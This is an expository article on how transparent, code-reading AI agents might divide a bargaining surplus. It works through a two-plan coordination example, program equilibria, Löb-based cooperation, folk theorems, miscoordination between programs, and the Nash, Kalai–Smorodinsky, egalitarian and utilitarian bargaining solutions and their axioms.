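# How transparent AI agents should divide a surplus

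## What is the problem of dividing a surplus between transparent AI agents?

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can gain by working together in more than one way but disagree about which way is best. For example, an employer and a union both lose from a strike, but they want different wages. The modern theory of such problems starts with the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two people who could cooperate in several ways and asked how much each should expect to get.

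Companies may soon leave this kind of bargaining to software. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) describes two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on how the systems should bargain. Unlike human negotiators, software agents can be transparent, meaning that each can read the other's source code before acting. The study of transparent agents is called open-source game theory, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a natural model for AI agents that transact with one another. Small versions of this setting already exist. In experiments reported in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs to play games for them, and the two sides exchanged code before play began.

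Transparent agents can make binding agreements of the form "I will do this if your code does that", which removes much of the worry about cheating. But they still have to choose an agreement, and if each insists on a different one, both can lose the whole gain from cooperating.

### The two-plan example

Suppose two companies want to run a joint project, and each sends an AI agent to choose between two plans, A and B. The agents choose at the same time, and the project goes ahead only if they choose the same plan. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

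| | Agent 2 picks plan A | Agent 2 picks plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks plan A | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 picks plan B | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

These payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences over lotteries (gambles over outcomes with known chances). Agent 1's utilities of 10, 4 and 0 mean that it is indifferent between plan B for certain and a 40% chance of plan A with nothing otherwise, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Agent 2 is indifferent between plan A for certain and a 25% chance of plan B with nothing otherwise.

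Preferences of this kind determine an agent's payoff numbers only up to a choice of zero and unit. As Nash pointed out, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au + b* for any positive *a*. Multiplying all of agent 2's payoffs by ten, for example, would not change any of its choices. Saying that a payoff of 4 for agent 1 is "the same amount" as a payoff of 4 for agent 2 therefore requires a further assumption, and several disputes about fair division depend on that assumption.

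If the agents fail to agree, they get the disagreement point, here (0, 0). The surplus is what they gain beyond that by agreeing. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that an agreement needs both parties, so either one can cause disagreement alone.

The agents may also use a joint lottery, in which both observe the same random device and follow its result. If the device selects plan A with probability *p*, agent 1 expects 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*, and agent 2 expects *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. A fair coin gives expected payoffs of (7, 2.5). The example has no side payments, so agent 1 cannot take plan A and hand over part of its 10. It can only offer a higher probability of plan B, and it loses two units for each unit agent 2 gains.

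The feasible set contains all the payoff pairs that the agents can reach. On a graph it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 4) and (10, 1). The edge from (4, 4) to (10, 1) is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which neither agent can gain without the other losing. If *x* is agent 1's payoff and *y* is agent 2's, every point on this edge satisfies *x* + 2*y* = 12, because (4 + 6*p*) + 2(4 − 3*p*) = 12 for every *p*. From any point below the edge, both agents could gain by moving to a point on it, for instance from (5, 2) to (6, 3).

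In the formal theory, a bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each problem.

Ordinary game theory does not settle which plan the agents should choose. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Both agents choosing plan A is an equilibrium because, although agent 2 prefers B, switching alone would cut its payoff from 1 to 0. Both choosing plan B is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, the agents randomise independently, with agent 1 picking A four times in five and agent 2 picking A two times in seven. They then match only about 37% of the time, and their expected payoffs are roughly 2.9 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, so each does worse than under the plan it likes less.

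Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic case for predicting an equilibrium. If everybody believed any other prediction, somebody would want to deviate from it. This argument is powerful when there is only one equilibrium, but it offers no way to choose among several. Joint lotteries worsen this problem because they make every point on the frontier self-enforcing. Once the lottery has selected a plan, each agent does best to follow it if the other does.

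### Three kinds of game

Stastny and colleagues classify coordination games by how much the agents disagree about which outcome to reach. The first three rows of the table below are their examples.

| Game | Both on the first plan | Both on the second plan | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric conflict | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric conflict | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
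| Two-plan example | 10, 1 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination the agents need only match, and neither cares how.

In the symmetric conflict, each agent prefers a different plan, but the game is the same if they swap roles. Any argument agent 1 makes for its plan therefore also works for agent 2's. If they choose between the plans by flipping a fair coin that both can see, each gets an expected payoff of 2.5 and nothing is wasted. Stastny and colleagues observe that every impartial standard of welfare, meaning one that ignores which agent is which, recommends this. If the agents randomise separately instead, each gets an expected payoff of only 1.2 in the symmetric equilibrium.

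The two-plan example can't be settled that way. Plan A has the larger total, 11 against 8, while Plan B gives equal payoffs and raises the lower one from 1 to 4. The agents could still flip a fair coin, but equal odds would no longer bring equal gains, and the best-known bargaining solutions pick different points along the frontier, from one end to the other. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for this situation, in which agents differ over the principle for choosing among outcomes that benefit both.

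Their own asymmetric game is less asymmetric than it looks. Doubling agent 2's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, but it turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 2) and (2, 4). The conflict is then symmetric, so an agent that attaches no meaning to units could still propose a fair coin flip. No rescaling does this for the two-plan example, because agent 1's favourite plan is worth 2.5 times its other plan, agent 2's favourite is worth four times its other plan, and these ratios stay the same in any unit.

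Asymmetry doesn't always cause a dispute, either. Stastny and colleagues consider a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Agent 2 slightly prefers the second, but no impartial standard supports it, because swapping the agents' payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). But in the two-plan example, both outcomes pass this test, and each agent can defend its preferred plan with a reasonable principle.

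### Focal points

People often manage to coordinate where equilibrium reasoning doesn't help. In his theory of how they do it, the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it stands out (*The Strategy of Conflict*, 1980; first published 1960). He asked people to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize if their partner named the same. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails.

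He then added a conflict of interest. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2; if both said tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though B's would have earned more by agreeing on tails. Given what the A's did, heads was worth about $1.45 to a B and tails about $0.82. But a focal point can help players agree and still give one side almost none of the benefit. If these players were paired at random, an A would expect about $1.66 and a B $1.25, which is what each would expect if everyone flipped a coin.

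The sample was small and informal, and the label "heads" has nothing to do with the payoffs. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, distinguish label-based focal points like heads from payoff-based ones, such as an equal split or the largest total. Symmetry is a payoff-based cue. In the symmetric conflict, exactly one point on the frontier treats both agents alike, so agents that look for equal treatment will find the same point.

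People can coordinate more easily on an outcome that is unique. Schelling gave people maps and asked them to pick a meeting place without talking. On a map with one house and many crossroads, everyone who went to the house met. On a map with several houses, choosing "the house" no longer identifies one place. The two-plan example resembles the map with several houses because the highest total, the equal payoffs and the equal odds each single out a different outcome. Schelling saw the same problem among theorists. Nash and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had proposed different mathematical solutions, which suggested to Schelling that mathematicians may not share enough taste to coordinate by mathematics alone.

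Labels could in principle settle which plan the agents choose. Plan A comes first in the alphabet, so if both companies had built in the convention "take the first plan listed", their agents would always choose it. Schelling argued that rationality doesn't forbid this. Two people who confidently and correctly expect each other to split $100 as 80 and 20 have made no error. The weakness for AI agents is that somebody has to write the list, and designers who foresaw the convention would compete over the order of the plans instead.

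Bargaining theory mostly ignores labels. Kıbrıs notes that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, however else they differ. The hard case for transparent agents is when those two features are roughly all that matters, and neither a label nor a shared history singles out a plan.

### Three meanings of "should"

"Which division should the agents converge on?" can be a request for a prediction. Nash defined a solution as what each party should expect to get, and Kıbrıs takes him to be describing what bargainers will do. On that reading, a rule is good if it fits real negotiations. For AI agents, the right prediction may be that they sometimes fail to agree. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on conflict between AI systems, argue in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in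 open-source bargaining* that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands, because there may be no single rational way to act. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni 2026) also does not assume that two AIs will reach an equilibrium or any bargaining solution.

The problem can also be to advise one company on which program to submit, given what it believes about the other. Baumann (2022) calls this the individual perspective in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose agent 1 can accept plan B and get 4 for certain, or insist on plan A and get 10 if agent 2 yields and 0 if it does not. Insisting has the higher expected payoff if agent 1 thinks the chance of agent 2 yielding is above 40%. For agent 2, which can accept a certain 1 or insist on a possible 4, the threshold is 25%. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to yield, both insist and get nothing,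 even though each followed good advice given its beliefs.

On the third reading, the problem is to find a common standard, a rule that all designers would do well to build into their agents. Baumann's planner perspective and Kıbrıs's picture of a bargaining rule as an arbitrator's prescription both fit this reading. A standard must also meet the requirement of the second reading, since designers will drop a rule if their agent gains by deserting it alone. That requirement excludes very few rules. Myerson recounts how the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a natural rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any theorist could regard their own selection rule as self-enforcing once people generally accepted it. "Always plan A" and "always plan B" would both qualify, so the case for one standard over another has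 to rest on something else, such as its fairness or the chance that designers with different interests would adopt it.

### What the model assumes

The two-plan example is idealised in three main ways. One is that both agents know both sets of payoffs. Nash assumed the same, along with a high degree of rationality and equal bargaining skill. Stastny and colleagues concede that common knowledge of payoffs may be unrealistic, because it is hard to get parties to disclose their preferences truthfully. For example, agent 2's company would gain a good deal by convincing agent 1 that plan A was worth −1 to the company, because agent 2 could then credibly refuse anything close to plan A.

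The second assumption is that each agent can read the other's code and that this code determines what the other does. A company could show one program and run another. It could also show a short program that hands every decision to a neural network, whose behaviour is hard to predict from its parameters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers both partial and full transparency, and DiGiovanni's model requires credible commitments but doesn't require that the AIs can verify each other's source code.

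Finally, there are only two agents, and they meet once. DiGiovanni also assumes two agents and points out that such a model doesn't explicitly include reputation. An agent that expects to deal with many others might turn down a division it would accept in a single meeting, to avoid looking like an easy partner.

These assumptions rule out some familiar explanations for why bargains fail, such as hidden information and broken promises, but the disagreement over principle remains. Baumann observes that one party can regard an outcome as fair while the other regards it as exploitation, even when everyone's payoffs are transparent. Both companies could publish all their code and payoff figures, and agent 1 could still hold out for plan A while agent 2 held out for plan B.

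## Why does reading each other's code not settle the division?

Open-source game theory grew out of a problem in which the players know what they want to agree on but can't trust each other to keep the agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

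*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same.

### How programs make cooperation safe

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. This enforces the deal without a court or a second round.

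Copy-matching is brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that somebody from a different community might write a slightly different version, and the two versions would defect against each other. Two companies could use the method only after agreeing on identical code, character for character.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that tolerate such differences because they respond to what the other program will do, not to how it is written. Their main example, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program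 that defects against it.

When two copies of DUPOC play each other, both cooperate once *k* is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. It looks as if both searches must run out, leaving both programs to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted defection.

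The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Take any statement C. If a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C itself. Critch and colleagues use a version for proofs of limited length. Here C is the statement that both programs cooperate, and a short enough proof of C does make C true, because each program cooperates on finding one. In outline, the argument has four steps:

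1. Build a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a short proof, both programs will cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The programs can then verify that it has one. Combining this with S gives them a proof that both will cooperate.
3. A program that finds such a proof cooperates. So if S has a short proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly the content of S, so the reasoning so far amounts to a proof of S.
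4. S therefore has a short proof, and by S both programs cooperate.

The same logic can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a second program, CUPOD, that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. It sounds friendlier than DUPOC, but two copies of it defect, because they search for a proof of defection rather than cooperation, and finding that proof would make both defect.

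In the two-plan example, Löb's theorem supports either plan equally well. If both agents run the program "choose plan A if you can prove that the other program will, and otherwise choose plan B", they both choose plan A. If the designers swap the letters in the program, both agents choose plan B.

Proofs are also difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find when the other program is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer programs that run the other program instead of reasoning about it. One of these, designed by Oesterheld, cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other simulating each other, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after 20 levels on average.

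A simulating program needs a starting action for the level where the chain of simulations ends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" is the obvious choice, but in the two-plan example the designer has to pick a plan. If both programs start from plan B, both always choose plan B. If agent 1's program starts from plan A and agent 2's from plan B, each chooses plan A about half the time, independently of the other, so they match only about half the time. Their expected payoffs are then roughly (3.5, 1.25), which is worse for both than plan B.

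Each of these designs leaves something for the designer to choose: the text to match, the statement to prove or the action to start from. The choice is easy when the players agree on the outcome they want. In the two-plan example, making it means choosing a division.

### What the folk theorems allow

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a general result about which outcomes programs can sustain in games. They can sustain every payoff pair that is feasible and individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The programs in the proof are again copy-matchers. Each contains the intended actions and a punishment, plays its part if the other program is identical, and punishes if it isn't.

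In the two-plan example, the harshest punishments are the mixtures from the game's third equilibrium, in which the agents randomise independently. Each agent's mixture makes both plans worth the same to the other agent, about 2.86 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2. These are the minimax payoffs, because any other mixture would leave the punished agent with a plan worth more. Every point on the Pareto frontier gives agent 1 at least 4 and agent 2 at least 1, so the threat of punishment can support all of them.

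Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover every division on the frontier, because his programs randomise independently. Suppose each agent's program flips its own fair coin to pick a plan. The plans match half the time, and the expected payoffs are (3.5, 1.25). If both programs used a single coin that both can see, the plans would always match and the expected payoffs would double to (7, 2.5). To be on the frontier, the agents must never mismatch, and programs that randomise separately can guarantee this only at the two ends, (10, 1) and (4, 4).

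*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) removed this limit with a lottery that the players control jointly. Each player submits the name of a lottery, a secret number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action drawn from its punishing mixture. If both name the same lottery, a fixed rule uses the fractional part of the two numbers' sum to pick the outcome.

For example, the agents can reach (6, 3) with a lottery that selects plan A when the remainder is below one third. If their secret numbers are 0.7 and 0.8, the sum is 1.5, the remainder is 0.5 and they follow plan B. If one player draws its number evenly from the whole range, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the other player cannot change the odds. If they name different lotteries, both use their fallbacks.

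With this device, programs can sustain every feasible payoff pair that gives the first agent at least 2.86 and the second at least 0.8. These pairs include the whole frontier and cover about 72% of the area of the triangle of feasible payoffs. They also include (3, 1), even though both agents would be better off with plan B. Cooper and colleagues prove nearly the same result for programs that simulate each other and share a source of randomness. Without shared randomness, programs that simulate each other can't sustain all the payoff pairs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

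This helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it makes cooperation a stable outcome. In the two-plan example, both plans were already stable, and the theorems mostly add more stable outcomes. Kalai and colleagues concede that their equilibria "still require a high degree of coordination". They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both happen to sign the same one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, see the same limit in the folk theorems. Players can reach any efficient outcome that is individually rational, but to agree on one, they might first have to agree on how the game would go without a deal.

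### Two programs that read each other perfectly

Suppose agent 1's company wants (6, 3) and submits this program: "If the other program will join a lottery with a one-third chance of plan A, join it. Otherwise choose plan A." Agent 2's company wants (4, 4) and submits "Choose plan B, whatever the other program does."

Each program is part of a program equilibrium. If agent 2's program joined the same lottery and otherwise chose plan B, the agents would get (6, 3). If agent 1's program always chose plan B, they would get (4, 4). In either case, neither company could gain by switching programs. But when the two submitted programs meet, agent 1's program reads that the other won't join the lottery and chooses plan A, while agent 2's program chooses plan B. Both agents get 0, although neither program misread anything or broke a promise.

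DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this miscoordination, meaning that each player uses a strategy from some efficient equilibrium, but the strategies don't belong to the same one. They observe that earlier work on program games studied the equilibria but not the failure to reach one. A milder fallback would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. If both programs used the punishing mixtures after a disagreement, the expected payoffs would be (2.86, 0.8), which is worse for both agents than (6, 3) or (4, 4).

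The company can write agent 1's program to yield when it sees that the other agent will choose plan B regardless, since 4 is better than 0. But if agent 1's program yields to fixed demands, the other side can profit by submitting a program that makes one.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot gives the two sides payoffs of (3, 1), the second gives (1, 3) and a third gives (1, 1). If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get 0. A stubborn program always picks its own side's favourite slot. A yielding program does the same unless the other program is stubborn, in which case it picks the other side's favourite.

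The yielding program never clashes with a stubborn one, but anyone who expects to face it does best to submit the stubborn program. If each side thinks the other is likely enough to submit the yielding program, both submit the stubborn one and the meeting doesn't happen. Two yielding programs also clash, because neither is the stubborn program and so each requests its own slot.

A more accommodating design can fail too. Critch and colleagues left open what DUPOC does against CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives a computer-checked proof in Lean that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, meaning that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either one produces the other. In the proof system used there, mirror images always take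 opposite actions.

That argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it also applies when the actions are plans A and B. Suppose agent 1 prefers A, and its program chooses A if it can prove that agent 2's program will too, and otherwise chooses B. Agent 2 prefers B, and its program chooses B if it can prove that agent 1's program will too, and otherwise chooses A. Neither program finds a proof, so agent 1 chooses B, agent 2 chooses A, and both again get 0.

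All these programs fail because each company must decide how its program will use the other's code before seeing that code. A program can use what it reads only in ways its designer provided for, and by the time agent 1's program reads all of agent 2's, neither company can change what it wrote.

With transparency, each company therefore has to guess which program the other will submit, just as each agent in the original game has to guess which plan the other will choose. The odds are the same in both games. Suppose agent 1's company is choosing between "always A" and "always B", and expects agent 2's company to submit one of the two. It does better with "always A" if it thinks there is more than a 2/7 chance, about 29%, that the other company will submit "always A" too.

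The result changes if one company writes its program after reading the other's. Suppose agent 1's company has irrevocably published its (6, 3) program. Agent 2's company can join the lottery and get 3, choose plan A and get 1, or choose plan B and get 0. It does best by joining, so the agents no longer miscoordinate.

But a company that expects the other to read its program and adapt has no reason to ask for only (6, 3). Agent 1's company could publish "always A", and agent 2's best reply would then give the agents (10, 1). If agent 2's company published "always B" first, the agents would get (4, 4). The division would depend on which company published first, so each would have a reason to commit before the other.

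The companies could also talk before either submits anything. Kalai and colleagues think talk would probably be enough for the buyer and seller, since real parties manage to sign the same contract. Sauerberg and Oesterheld are less hopeful about games with a conflict of interest, because each player gains by claiming to expect its own favourite outcome, whatever it believes. Programs that renegotiate after a clash face a similar difficulty, since both must name the same improvement. Talking gives the companies a chance to agree, but they would still have to negotiate the division itself.

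### Partial transparency and programs that learn

Real agents will rarely see all of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models partial transparency by giving each program a belief that assigns a probability to each program its opponent might be. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, while under no transparency it stays the same whichever program the opponent submits.

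Two of the paper's theorems bear on the division. One applies when both players can make their programs take any action without changing what the opponent sees. Programs that don't randomise can then sustain only the pure equilibria of the original game, in which each player picks a definite action. Transparency therefore helps only if it exposes a change in behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, these programs can sustain only mutual defection.

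The other theorem shows that any pure equilibrium of the original game remains a program equilibrium at every level of transparency, from none to full. Each player can submit a program that ignores what it reads and always takes its equilibrium action. Neither player can then gain by switching programs, because the other's action won't change. In the two-plan example, "both choose A" and "both choose B" therefore remain equilibria however much the agents can see, though more transparency can add other agreements.

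The paper also reports experiments with eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. In the second, they always defect and each gets 0. The third is an intermediate equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times in 18 and each player's expected payoff is 1.5. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every simulated population ended in full cooperation.

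As transparency increases, cooperation appears suddenly. Transparency here runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. When programs required 100% probability instead, they cooperated only under full transparency.

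These experiments do select among equilibria, but only between outcomes that both players rank the same way. Cooperation spreads because it gives every player more than defection does. The players rank plan A and plan B differently, and the paper doesn't address such choices.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces written programs with something closer to neural networks. Each player chooses a set of numbers, and both players' numbers together determine how likely each is to cooperate. In the simplest case, each player chooses a single number, and the coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other's number compared with its own. At γ = 0, neither player responds to the other's number. Each player starts with even odds of cooperating, then repeatedly adjusts its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff.

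Whether they learn to cooperate depends on a threshold:

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

Here R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the lone defector's payoff and S the lone cooperator's. With the payoffs at the start of this discussion, γ* = (3 + 0 − 2 + 1) / (2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 1/3. If each player's behaviour responds to the other's number more than a third as strongly as to its own, selfish learning moves towards cooperation at first. Below that threshold, it moves towards defection. The same threshold holds in a version with small neural networks. But when the networks had to learn the coupling from scratch, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although they could represent cooperation.

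Todorov and colleagues study only symmetric games, so they too leave the division open. Their learning rule does pick a plan in the two-plan example, but its choice depends on the units in which each company happened to write its payoffs. With the coupling at 1, both agents always have the same probability of choosing plan A. If they start at even odds, agent 1's adjustments push this probability up twice as hard as agent 2's push it down, and the agents drift to plan A. Multiplying all of agent 2's payoffs by ten changes none of its preferences, but it makes agent 2's push five times as strong as agent 1's, and the agents drift to plan B.

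## Which division does each main bargaining solution recommend?

Transparency doesn't determine how the agents divide the surplus, so each company still has to give its agent a rule for choosing a point on the frontier. Economists have proposed several such rules, called bargaining solutions. In the two-plan example, four of the best known each recommend a different lottery, and a coin flip between the agents' favourite plans is a fifth.

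Let *q* be the probability of plan B. Agent 1 then expects *x* = 10 − 6*q*, and agent 2 expects *y* = 1 + 3*q*. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoffs move along the frontier from (10, 1) to (4, 4). In the general formulas below, S is the feasible set and *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂) is the disagreement point. In this example *d* is (0, 0), so each agent's payoff is also its gain from agreeing.

### Five rules applied to one game

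Nash chose the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains, (*x* − *d*₁)(*y* − *d*₂). In the two-plan example the product is

(10 − 6*q*)(1 + 3*q*) = 10 + 24*q* − 18*q*².

The product of the two agents' expected payoffs has slope 24 − 36*q*, which is zero at *q* = 2/3. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with a two-thirds chance of plan B, which gives expected payoffs of (6, 3). Their product is 18, compared with 10 under plan A and 16 under plan B.

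Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that looks at the most each agent could hope for. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the highest payoffs that agents 1 and 2 can get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the frontier point at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

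(*x* − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*y* − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂).

In the example, *m*₁ is 10 and *m*₂ is 4. Setting (10 − 6*q*)/10 equal to (1 + 3*q*)/4 gives 40 − 24*q* = 10 + 30*q*, so *q* = 5/9. The payoffs are about (6.67, 2.67), so each agent gets two-thirds of its best payoff. Kıbrıs also credits the rule to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1953.

The egalitarian solution equalises the two agents' gains, regardless of each agent's best possible payoff. It chooses the highest point at which *x* − *d*₁ = *y* − *d*₂. It belongs to a family of rules that keep the two gains in a fixed ratio, which *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced. In the example, 10 − 6*q* = 1 + 3*q* only when *q* = 1, so the agents choose plan B with certainty.

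The utilitarian solution maximises the total, *x* + *y*, which here is 11 − 3*q*. This is highest at *q* = 0, so the agents choose plan A for certain. The idea of adding up everyone's good is much older than game theory, but its best-known formal defence is Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

A company with no taste for formulas might propose a fair coin over each agent's favourite outcome, which gives (7, 2.5).

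| Rule | *q* | Payoffs | Total | Agent 1's share of its best payoff | Agent 2's share of its best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1 | 4, 4 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| Nash | 2/3 | 6, 3 | 9 | 60% | 75% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5/9 | 6.67, 2.67 | 9.33 | 67% | 67% |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 7, 2.5 | 9.5 | 70% | 62.5% |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 10, 1 | 11 | 100% | 25% |

Each rule in the table is better for agent 1 and worse for agent 2 than the rule above it. Two companies that care only about their own payoffs would therefore rank the five rules in opposite orders.

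### The axioms

Nash justified his product rule by listing conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, now known as axioms, and proving that only this rule meets them all. Later theorists used the same method with different axioms. In the table below, F(S, *d*) is the outcome that a rule picks, F₁ and F₂ are the two agents' payoffs in that outcome, and S ⊆ T means that every outcome in S is also in T.

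| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No other feasible outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the other | If (*x*, *y*) is in S, *x* ≥ F₁(S, *d*) and *y* ≥ F₂(S, *d*), then (*x*, *y*) = F(S, *d*) |
| Symmetry | If the problem looks the same after the agents swap places, they get equal payoffs | If S contains (*y*, *x*) whenever it contains (*x*, *y*), and *d*₁ = *d*₂, then F₁(S, *d*) = F₂(S, *d*) |
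| Scale invariance | A new zero or unit for an agent's utility changes the numbers but not the agreement | F(λ(S), λ(*d*)) = λ(F(S, *d*)) for every λ(*x*, *y*) = (*k*₁*x* + *c*₁, *k*₂*y* + *c*₂) with *k*₁, *k*₂ > 0 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing outcomes that the rule did not pick doesn't change its choice | If S ⊆ T and F(T, *d*) is in S, then F(S, *d*) = F(T, *d*) |
| Individual monotonicity | New options don't hurt an agent if the other agent's best payoff stays the same | If S ⊆ T and *m*ⱼ(S, *d*) = *m*ⱼ(T, *d*), then Fᵢ(S, *d*) ≤ Fᵢ(T, *d*), where *j* is the agent other than *i* |
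| Strong monotonicity | New options never hurt either agent | If S ⊆ T, then F₁(S, *d*) ≤ F₁(T, *d*) and F₂(S, *d*) ≤ F₂(T, *d*) |

Nash used the first four axioms. He based efficiency on each person's wish to get as much as possible from the bargain, and symmetry on equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance holds because preferences fix utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit.

Nash defends independence by supposing that two people would settle on a certain bargain if everything in a set T were possible. They should then be willing to agree in advance not to attempt any bargain outside a smaller set S, within T, that contains that bargain. This agreement leaves them facing S, so they should choose the same bargain when only S is possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected this axiom and replaced it with individual monotonicity.

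The theorems on monotonicity also assume free disposal, meaning an agent can throw away part of its payoff. In the two-plan example, free disposal adds points such as (10, 0) and (0, 4) to the feasible set but doesn't change any of the five recommendations.

The table gives each rule's recommendations in the original game and in four slight variants. Comparing them shows which axioms each rule breaks.

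| Game | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Fair coin | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 6.67, 2.67 | 7, 2.5 | 10, 1 |
| Plan A has at most a 2/3 chance | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 | 8, 2 |
| Plan A pays (10, 2) | 4, 4 | 8, 2.67 | 7.27, 2.91 | 7, 3 | 10, 2 |
| A third plan pays (8, 3.5) | 4, 4 | 8, 3.5 | 8.18, 3.27 | 7, 2.5 | 8, 3.5 |
| Only plan B exists | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

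If a regulation caps the chance of plan A at two-thirds, the agents lose only the outcomes that give agent 1 more than 8. The original Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and coin outcomes all remain available. The Nash solution stays at (6, 3), as independence requires. The other two solutions change because both depend on agent 1's best payoff, which drops from 10 to 8.

When plan A gives agent 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1, agent 2's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 3 to 2.67, even though the only change to the game favours it. This violates individual monotonicity, since agent 1's best payoff is still 10. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same change raises both agents' payoffs.

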